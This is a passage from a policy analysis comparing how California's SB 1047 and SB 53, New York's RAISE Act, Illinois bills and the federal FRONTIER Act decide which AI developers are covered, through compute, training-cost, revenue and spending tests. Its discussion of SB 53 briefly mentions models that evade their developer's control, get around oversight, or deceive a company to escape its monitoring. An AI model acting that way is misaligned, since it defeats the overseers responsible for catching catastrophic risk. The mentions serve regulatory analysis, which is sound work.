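At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so it meets both conditions. If the price falls below $1.44, the same run costs less than $100 million and is no longer covered. Below that price, the size of the smallest covered run depends only on how much compute $100 million buys.

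| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute that $100 million buys | Smallest covered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Estimates in 2024 of the cost of training with 10^26 operations fell on both sides of $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated about $70 million. thezvi cites the same figure from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, along with $110 million for a developer renting older A100 chips. If $70 million was right, the cost condition had already raised the effective compute threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill reached the governor. The bill didn't specify which chip to price, so a developer near the threshold had some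 leeway in calculating its cost.

Falling prices also limited what the state agency could achieve by lowering the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run needed more than 7.2 × 10^25 operations to cost $100 million. If the agency had decided that models above 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, models between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations would still have been outside the law.

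The effect is reversed in Illinois' SB 3444, where exceeding either figure is enough. If the bill prices compute in the same way, at a price of $2 the cost figure covers runs from 7.2 × 10^25 operations upward. Below $1.44, it covers no runs that the compute figure doesn't already cover.

#### Would the test have narrowed or widened?

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that coverage would grow, the opposite of what thezvi expected. In a letter, the firm cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year and argued that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year.

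Both predictions can be right, because the amount of compute that $100 million buys can grow while more developers exceed it. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year and developers use 4.1 times as much each year, their spending per run nearly triples, and more of them pass $100 million. If they instead increase compute by less than about 43% a year, their spending per run falls, and over time some of them drop below $100 million.

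If pretraining runs stopped growing, a cost condition could reduce coverage even if models were as capable as before. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs $417 million. If a developer repeated that run every year while prices fell by 30% a year, it would be paying about $100 million after four years and would no longer be covered in the fifth. A compute threshold alone would still cover it. SB 1047's inflation adjustment would have ended coverage slightly sooner.

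The letter's other evidence was weaker. It argued that even early-stage start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing companies that had raised more than that from investors. But the money a company raises is not the compute cost of a single model, and the model also had to exceed 10^26 operations. The letter also counted three existing models above the fine-tuning figure of 3 × 10^25, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but that figure would not have applied to them because they were trained from scratch.

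### New York's test and its distillation rule

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model of the first kind at a compute cost above $5 million.

The duties applied only to a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. The act set no period for this total, so spending from all years counted. The act exempted universities' academic research. A company that bought the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model took over the seller's status as a large developer.

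The $5 million figure has caused some confusion because it moved between versions of the bill. In the first version, the New York State Legislature put it in the definition of a large developer, who needed at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million. That version set no minimum cost for distilled models, so a large developer would have had duties for even its cheapest one. Both versions circulated online, and a commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong post, asked where to find the later one, which set a $5 million minimum for distilled models.

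In the final version, anyone who had trained a frontier model of the first kind automatically met the total-spending test, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The test mattered only for companies whose models were all distilled.

In the earlier example, a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then trains a smaller one on the large model's outputs with 8 × 10^24. At $2 per chip-hour, the first costs about $417 million and the second about $11 million. The smaller model is below the EU's compute threshold, but under the RAISE Act it would have been a frontier model, because it cost more than $5 million and was trained on the outputs of a covered model. The company would have had to put safeguards in place and publish a safety protocol for it before release.

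But a different company that distilled the same small model from the large one's outputs would have had no duties until its own spending on such models exceeded $100 million. The rule therefore covered a leading developer's own smaller models much better than it covered rivals' copies, which are the greater worry in the catch-up scenario.

The definition of distillation was also fairly narrow. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct output, and only when the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning in which a larger model only scored the answers would probably not have counted. A model distilled from another distilled model would probably not have counted either, because the original model had to be a frontier model of the first kind.

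### What counts as training cost?

#### The final run or all the experiments

According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A cost test that counted experiments could therefore produce a figure several times higher than one that counted only the successful training run.

The first version of the RAISE Act counted compute used "in training a model", which was open to interpretation. The final version counted only compute for "the final training run". That excludes experiments but is ambiguous for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 6.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $181 million at $2 per chip-hour. If "the final training run" means both stages, the model is covered. If it means only the last stage, the cost is about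 $90 million and the model is not covered. The first reading fits the purpose of the act better, but the wording allows either.

#### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known example of this problem. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, it estimated that training cost about $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The company stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of developing the model.

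DeepSeek's method is close to the one in the final RAISE Act, which counts the final run at rental prices. Counting every experiment would have raised the figure, perhaps by a lot, but V3 still wouldn't have met either state's main test, because both also required a minimum amount of compute. At the chip speed assumed above, V3's 2.8 million chip-hours come to about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of that minimum.

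The accounting would have mattered only under New York's distillation rule. If V3 had been distilled from a covered model, its $5.6 million cost would have been just above the rule's minimum, though a GPU rental price below about $1.79 an hour would have brought it under. Even above the minimum, DeepSeek would have had no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

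#### Rented or owned chips

Many leading developers own their chips or use a parent company's, and can calculate the cost of a run in several ways. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and runs them all for 30 days. At the speed assumed above, the chips perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

- At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $144 million.
- If the developer spreads the purchase price over four years, the 30 days cost about $62 million, plus electricity and staff.
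- If it counts the whole purchase, the run costs $3 billion.

The model would be covered under the first and third methods but not the second. Both legislatures chose market rental prices, which make the calculated cost the same regardless of who owns the chips. SB 1047 used the same approach for penalties, and thezvi welcomed this because it stopped companies from manipulating their accounts.

"Average" prices still left some room for judgement, because cloud companies charge less for long contracts than for short rentals and large customers negotiate discounts. New York specified average *published* prices in the United States. These are easier to check than private contract prices and probably higher, so New York's test would have covered slightly more models.

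#### Who checks the figure

Both states let developers assess their own costs. SB 1047 would have given the state some outside information by requiring operators of large computing clusters to assess whether customers using enough compute to train a covered model intended to train one. This would have helped less with developers that trained on their own chips.

SB 1047 also based its maximum fines on the cost of the training compute, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million run, that is about $14 million and $42 million. New York's first version likewise based fines on compute cost and required large developers to report the total to the attorney general every year. The final version set fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million instead and dropped the reporting duty. Fixed maximums made fines simpler, but without the annual reports the state had no regular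 figure to compare with a developer's own assessment.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, citing the trigger as a main reason. He wrote that the debate was about whether a threshold should rest on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He warned that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

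He also thought the bill covered too much because it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

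The objection that the bill left out smaller models is accurate. The first version could have covered some of them through its similar-performance condition, but Wiener removed that condition after critics said the bill would burden small developers. One of the reasons given for the veto was therefore partly the result of a concession to the bill's opponents. Even the first version would have missed a small model that was dangerous in one field, such as biology, but did not score highly on general benchmarks.

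Supporters mostly responded by defending the need for oversight. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. In reply to the complaint about burdens, thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

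thezvi's earlier argument about the cost condition comes closest to an answer on smaller models. If the most capable models are also the most expensive, a cheaper general model is unlikely to add a danger that a covered model didn't already pose. This worked reasonably well in 2024, when more pretraining compute was the main route to better general models. It is weaker when distillation or better algorithms let a cheap model come close to an expensive one, because the cheap model's developer may have no safeguards at all. It also has little to say about specialised models.

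SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the same compute threshold instead of adopting a trigger based on risk. The duties changed more than the trigger. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits, while SB 53 relies mainly on publishing safety information and reporting incidents.

### Why New York dropped the cost test

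New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. In later negotiations over the final law, the state adopted California's definitions, including the revenue test. The practical advantage is that a company doing business in both states can use one set of definitions. The cost test had never been in force, so there was no evidence on whether developers would misreport their costs or regulators would fail to check them.

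The change removed the dependence on rental prices and replaced an estimate of one training run's cost with a figure that companies already calculate for their accounts. It also dropped the distillation rule, which SB 53's definitions do not contain, so the small distilled model in the earlier example is not a frontier model in either state.

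## What does the $500 million revenue tier add?

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the law firm ZwillGen. The law's revenue test sorts frontier developers into two tiers, which determine how much they must publish about risk, whether the state learns about models they use only internally, and whether the state can fine them.

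### Who is a large frontier developer?

A frontier developer moves into the heavier tier if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Under the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

The definitions don't limit revenue to sales in California or to sales of AI, and they don't explain "gross revenues" or control. In ordinary accounting, money that investors pay for shares is not revenue, so a laboratory could raise $10 billion without moving closer to the threshold. A developer near $500 million may also have some discretion in calculating the figure. If it sells its model through a cloud company, for example, it may count the customer's full payment as revenue or only its own share, depending on the contract.

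Each January, a developer can add up the previous year's sales and know its tier for the rest of the year. Planning a long training run is harder, because the tier at release may depend on sales in a year that hasn't ended yet.

### What each tier requires

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user.

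The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, sets out the duties of each tier:

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | basic facts: website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | the same facts, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators |
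| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | yes | yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes, and none about compliance with its own framework |
| Protect employees who report dangers | yes | yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
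| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of its models | no | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty | no | up to $1 million per violation |

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also concludes that most of the obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

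The framework is the most important of the heavier duties. Developers must use it to explain how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they do in response, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and how they use outside assessors. It must also cover risks from their internal use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

SB 53 sets no standards for the content of a large developer's safety framework, but a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The revenue test therefore determines whether a company's published safety framework is binding. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

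The other main difference is the penalty. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue must report critical incidents, but according to the committee, only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

### How the revenue test entered the bill

According to AGORA, Senator Wiener's bill was proposed on January 7, 2025. As late as July 8, the bill relied on compute alone. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and gave all large developers the same duties. The bill's findings said it had no separate size test because the compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers that were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

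The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated July 16, described amendments that Wiener had accepted. Under them, a developer counted as large only if it also had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The amendments also deleted the finding that compute alone captured only highly resourced developers.

The committee said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It noted that Anthropic had mentioned the $100 million figure days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules.

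The committee also presented the revenue test as a response to the California Report, which had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. This argument is weak because a company's sales don't show how capable or risky its model is, and the report had advised against thresholds of this kind.

In September the legislature raised the figure to $500 million and created the two tiers. The effect depended on the developer's size. Suppose that three developers have each trained a model above the compute threshold:

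| Version of SB 53 | Revenue test | Developer with $40 million | Developer with $300 million | Developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | none | all duties | all duties | all duties |
| July 16 amendments | above $100 million, developer only | no duties | all duties | all duties |
| September 5, as enacted | above $500 million, including affiliates | lighter duties | lighter duties | all duties |

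The final version was therefore stricter than the July 16 version for the smallest of these developers and more lenient for the middle one. It also closed a gap in the July amendments, which counted only the developer's own revenue. Under those amendments, a corporate group might have kept its AI laboratory's revenue below $100 million by putting the laboratory in a separate company with few sales.

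The September amendments also removed the heavier tier's independent audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

#### Smaller models from covered companies

Another September change limited the final law to models that are themselves above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and this limit matters more if pretraining stalls. The July text applied to a large developer's foundation models in general, including those below the threshold. The developer could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but its safety protocol had to explain how it made that choice.

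GPT-5, which may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, illustrates the difference. If OpenAI had already trained another model above the threshold, the July text would have required it to cover GPT-5 in its protocol or explain how it decided to leave the model out. The enacted law has no such requirement. The July version used compute to identify the company and then regulated its models more broadly, which would have worked better for a developer whose newest model was smaller than an older one.

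### The same tier in New York and Illinois

New York's switch from training-cost tests to California's revenue tier matters most for laboratories funded mainly by investors. Under the version the legislature passed in 2025, a company that had spent $139 million on computation for a single frontier model would have had to meet all the act's requirements, even if it had no sales. When the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same company will face the heavier tier's requirements only if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026.

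Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day and uses the same revenue figure, so a developer can do one calculation for all three states. The drawback is that all three states will put the same developers in the lighter tier. If California's legislature later changes its test, New York and Illinois will presumably have to amend their laws to match.

California's Department of Technology can start such a change through its annual recommendations, which can propose criteria based on what models can do as well as new compute and revenue thresholds. But only the legislature can adopt them. The July bill would have let the attorney general change the definition by regulation, but extending it to less well-resourced developers would still have required new legislation.

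### Whose revenue counts

The revenue test counts all of a group's sales, so it has almost no effect on which tier the largest companies fall in. Alphabet and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising, and so pass $500 million in less than two days. Whether either company is in the heavier tier therefore depends entirely on whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

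A large company that is new to AI could also qualify immediately. Saudi Aramco, the oil company, is on Epoch's list of developers with a model of at least 10^25 operations. If it trained one above 10^26, it would become a large frontier developer under SB 53's definitions, even if it never sold access to the model. This seems reasonable if the test is meant to find companies that can afford the duties, but the revenue figure doesn't measure how many people use a company's AI.

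The affiliate rule can also put a laboratory with few sales of its own in the heavier tier. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a year, so SpaceX's revenue would probably count toward xAI's total.

Large investors don't have the same effect unless they control the laboratory. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, Google has committed up to $40 billion, and both are among its top shareholders. If either company counted as an affiliate, Anthropic would have exceeded $500 million from the start. They probably don't, because Anthropic's arrangements aim to keep control with its founders and an independent trust. Two laboratories with the same models, staff and funding could therefore be in different tiers because one is a subsidiary and the other is independent.

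### Anthropic's revenue as a test case

A test that uses last year's revenue will be slow to catch a fast-growing laboratory. Anthropic is a good example because its sales are now public. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the company's booked revenue for three years, and Daily Sabah reports matching figures.

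| Calendar year | Booked revenue | Above $100 million? | Above $500 million? | Year in which the result would apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | no | no | 2024 |
| 2024 | $386 million | yes | no | 2025 |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | yes | yes | 2026 |

Companies and journalists often quote a run rate instead, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, from the technology research firm Futurum Group, puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion in December 2024. So the company entered 2025 with a run rate twice SB 53's threshold, but its booked revenue for 2024 was below the threshold.

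The two sets of figures are consistent. Going from $87 million to $1 billion in eleven months requires growth of about 25% a month. Revenue over the twelve months on that path adds up to about $390 million, close to the $386 million that Anthropic booked.

On the same path, Anthropic's run rate passed $500 million around September 2024. If SB 53 had already been in force, Anthropic would not have become a large frontier developer until January 2026, about 16 months later. By the end of 2025 its run rate was $9 billion, according to Futurum, but its status under the law would still have depended on the 2024 figure of $386 million.

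The $500 million tier could have mattered for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Epoch speculatively estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If that is right, SB 53 would have required only the basic report, with no summary of risk assessments and no binding framework. Under the July version, with its $100 million test, Anthropic would have had all the duties that year.

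Measuring revenue over the most recent twelve months instead of the calendar year would remove most of the delay. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1,163 million, so its twelve-month total probably passed $500 million around February, three months before the release of Claude Opus 4. But a developer's duties could then change at any point in the year.

The delay made no difference for Anthropic. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the company's 2025 revenue counted, and it was about nine times the threshold. Anthropic also told the Assembly committee that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. The delay could matter more for the next laboratory that grows this quickly, especially if it publishes less of its own accord.

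### The case for using revenue

Anthropic supported the revenue test. In its letter to the committee, it praised SB 53 for focusing on large companies and sparing smaller ones, which it said were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

The $500 million revenue test doesn't really help predict which developers will build a model above 10^26 operations, because it only affects companies that have already trained one or begun to. This includes developers in the lower tier.

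The point about burdens is more serious. The committee similarly said that the stricter duties should fall on "better-resourced" developers. But at $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. A start-up that can pay for this can probably also pay a few people to write and maintain a safety framework, particularly since SB 53 lets the developer decide what goes in it.

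The argument about burdens gets stronger as computation gets cheaper and more companies can afford a training run above the compute threshold. Even in its conservative scenario, Epoch projected 61 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2030. Some of their developers might by then be ordinary businesses whose models are far behind the best. A revenue test would keep these businesses out of the heavier tier without the legislature having to raise the threshold. But because the test measures company size, it would also exempt from that tier a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

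Revenue is also easier for a state to verify than training cost, because an investigator could check it against bank records and contracts. It is harder for anyone else to check, because private companies rarely publish their accounts. Until Anthropic filed for its share sale, outsiders mostly had to rely on run rates and press reports, and could have misjudged whether its 2025 revenue passed the threshold.

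Revenue matters little under SB 53 as a possible sign of whether a company can pay a fine, because the maximum penalty doesn't rise with revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and about 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

### The case against using revenue

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless it was amended. In a joint letter, they objected to the revenue test and argued that the bill should focus on the model's risk instead of the developer's size, because a small company can build a model as capable as a large company's. They quoted the California Report's warning against developer-level thresholds. They also wrote that the bill applied to models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but this overlooks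 the duties in the bill's lower tier.

The groups' example, DeepSeek, doesn't fit their argument well. DeepSeek-V3 was far below the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would change nothing. To show a weakness of the revenue test, they needed a company with a very large training run and small sales.

The business groups preferred a risk-based framework for all frontier models, which would probably have brought more companies under the stricter rules. In the same letter, they asked for softer rules in other respects, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents.

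#### A laboratory with nothing to sell

The most serious problem with the revenue test is a well-funded laboratory that has no products. Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. Under SB 53 the company is a frontier developer, but few of the duties would apply to it:

- It doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. Sharing it with outside testers doesn't count.
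- It doesn't have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks of internal use, because only large frontier developers have these duties.
- If someone steals the model's weights, it has to report the theft only if this results in death or injury.

A company below the revenue threshold would still have to report a model that deceived the company to get around its monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increased catastrophic risk. It would also have to protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about risk. But the state would have no regular source of information about the company. The committee justified the duty to report on internal use by arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released. That reason applies at least as strongly to a laboratory that never releases anything,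 but the revenue test exempts such a laboratory.

A company's revenue can be much smaller than its resources, as Anthropic's accounts show. In 2024 it had an operating loss of $2.98 billion on revenue of $386 million, which implies operating costs of about $3.4 billion, almost nine times its revenue. In 2023 its revenue was only $41 million but its operating costs were about $590 million, so its spending was already above $500 million two years before its revenue was.

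## Why do newer proposals count spending on AI development?

A company with little revenue can still spend billions of dollars on AI, as Anthropic did before its revenue grew sharply. The 2026 federal proposals therefore count a company's spending on AI development, either together with its revenue or as an alternative to it. Some supporters go further and argue that frontier AI laws should focus mainly on companies instead of models.

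### The case for a trigger on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that legal duties begin when a company spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on this work in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one, and it has no compute threshold. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

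Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

Compute is also getting harder to define. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so legislators have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If models one day keep learning while people use them, legislators will have to decide whether all that use counts as training. The problem is harder when a company uses a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model with far less compute. Legislators could cover the new model because of its origin, but a regulator would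 then have to work out how much of the invention came from the covered model rather than the staff. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in California but not in New York. Counting a company's total spending on AI development avoids most of these problems because nobody has to assign each operation to a particular model.

Some dangers also come from how a company works. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method, or an insider could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no access to dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has some of it.

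Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, so American law regulates drugs one product at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of banking law applies to the institution. They think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their systems after release and have to defend them against new attacks.

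They also expect a company-based trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than the models. This argument is more convincing for which companies lead than for how much they spend. Anthropic's operating costs grew nearly sixfold from 2023 to 2024, so a dollar threshold can also go out of date quickly.

### Two objections

A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks, for example through the common-control tests in banking regulation. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion attempt would be obvious. This seems right for a company that spends $20 billion a year, but less so for one near the threshold that regulators don't yet watch.

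The more difficult objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they "do not have any very good answer". If only a few firms behind the frontier could build models with these capabilities, separate rules might cover those firms. If many could, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because the most advanced models would pose unique risks.

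A spending trigger can miss developers who spend less, and how much that matters depends on how far ahead the biggest spenders are. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The trigger covers the right companies and gives the public a few months of warning if models are dangerous only while they are at the frontier, but it misses some of the developers who matter if the danger comes from what everyone can do four months later.

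Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrid triggers, such as one that requires both a model above 10^26 operations and a minimum amount of annual spending. They call these a possible intermediate step toward a trigger based only on the company.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the release of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the draft set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. Under the draft, a company with little or no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute post, calls this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence is valued in the billions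 but has little or no revenue.

The bill removed revenue from the lowest tier and added spending to the two higher ones. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets these conditions and duties:

| Tier | Condition | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
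| Large frontier developer | also had, over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures | publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | also had, over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in those expenditures | hire a licensed independent organisation for ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

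A developer in any tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Both dollar tests include affiliates, and a developer recalculates them on the first day of every month.

The spending tests determine how closely outsiders examine a company. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. A very large developer's assessor also judges whether the framework is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute estimates that only about five companies would fall in this tier.

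Smaller frontier developers would still face enforcement. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer, and each day would count as a separate violation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But only the assessors of very large developers would have to refer such risks to the Secretary, so the government might learn of a dangerous model at a smaller company too late.

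#### What counts as spending

The bill defines AI-related development expenditures as "amounts paid or incurred" that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". These amounts count regardless of whether the company's accounts or tax returns treat them as "expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so a company can't reduce its total by recording a cost as a long-term asset.

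The definition covers more than frontier AI, because the bill borrows its meaning of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute that includes almost any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Spending on research into ad ranking or self-driving cars would probably count. Companies would still fall outside the bill unless they had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the broad definition could put a large technology company in the top tier even if its frontier model was a side project.

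An earlier draft statute, Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, defined spending more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act. It counted only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, including staff, data and contracted services but not general overhead. The threshold was $1 billion over 36 months, as in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but the draft set no minimum for revenue or compute.

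#### Laboratories with little or no revenue

The large tier's revenue condition is low, at more than $50 million over three years, or an average of about $17 million a year. A laboratory with no revenue does not meet it, however much it spends.

The company in the earlier example, which raised $5 billion and uses its model only for its own research, would be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act but not a large one. As under SB 53, it wouldn't have to produce a release report or a safety framework, and it wouldn't need an audit. It would have to report incidents, including theft of its model's weights even if nobody got hurt, a case SB 53 doesn't require developers to report. The Canary Institute credits the bill with fixing the loophole and expects it to show what Safe Superintelligence is doing. The bill is better than the draft, but a laboratory that released nothing and reported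 no incidents could still disclose almost as little as before.

The bill also leaves "gross revenues" undefined. If interest counted, $5 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $200 million a year and could put the laboratory in the large tier. But companies outside finance normally report interest separately from revenue, so this reading is uncertain.

The spending test works much better for a young company that has some sales. Anthropic's operating costs for 2023 and 2024 were about $4 billion. Even if only a third of that went to development, its development spending exceeded $1 billion by the end of 2024, and its revenue over those two years was well above $50 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's tests, Anthropic would have been a large developer by January 2025 at the latest, if it had already begun training a model above 10^26 operations. That is four months before it released Claude Opus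 4 and a year before SB 53's revenue test would have covered it.

Anthropic's revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 adds up to $5.012 billion, which also just passes the top tier's $5 billion condition. Whether the company met the $10 billion spending condition in January 2026 depends on how much of its costs the bill would count. If all its costs from 2023 and 2024 counted, it would have needed another $6 billion of counted costs in 2025.

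#### Thresholds that can only rise

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the result. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill's criteria don't fit this power very well. Under them, the thresholds should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account inflation, the cost of training and advances in algorithms. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower both the dollar and compute thresholds, which only Congress could do. The Canary Institute wants the bill to let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold.

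The choice of trigger matters more because the FRONTIER Act would override state law. Rep. Trahan's office describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kinds of laws the bill targets, since all three cover transparency, audits or incident reporting. A large oil company that trained one model above 10^26 operations but spent only $300 million on AI would have to publish and follow a safety framework in California, while under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the basic duties.

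### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed a different combination in June 2026. It would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and had either more than $500 million in annual AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending.

Revenue and spending are alternative conditions here, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires both. The difference is clearest for Aster, Birch and Cedar, the three imaginary developers from the first section, together with a start-up called Dogwood and a research laboratory called Elm. Suppose that their revenue and spending have been the same for three years and that all their revenue comes from AI:

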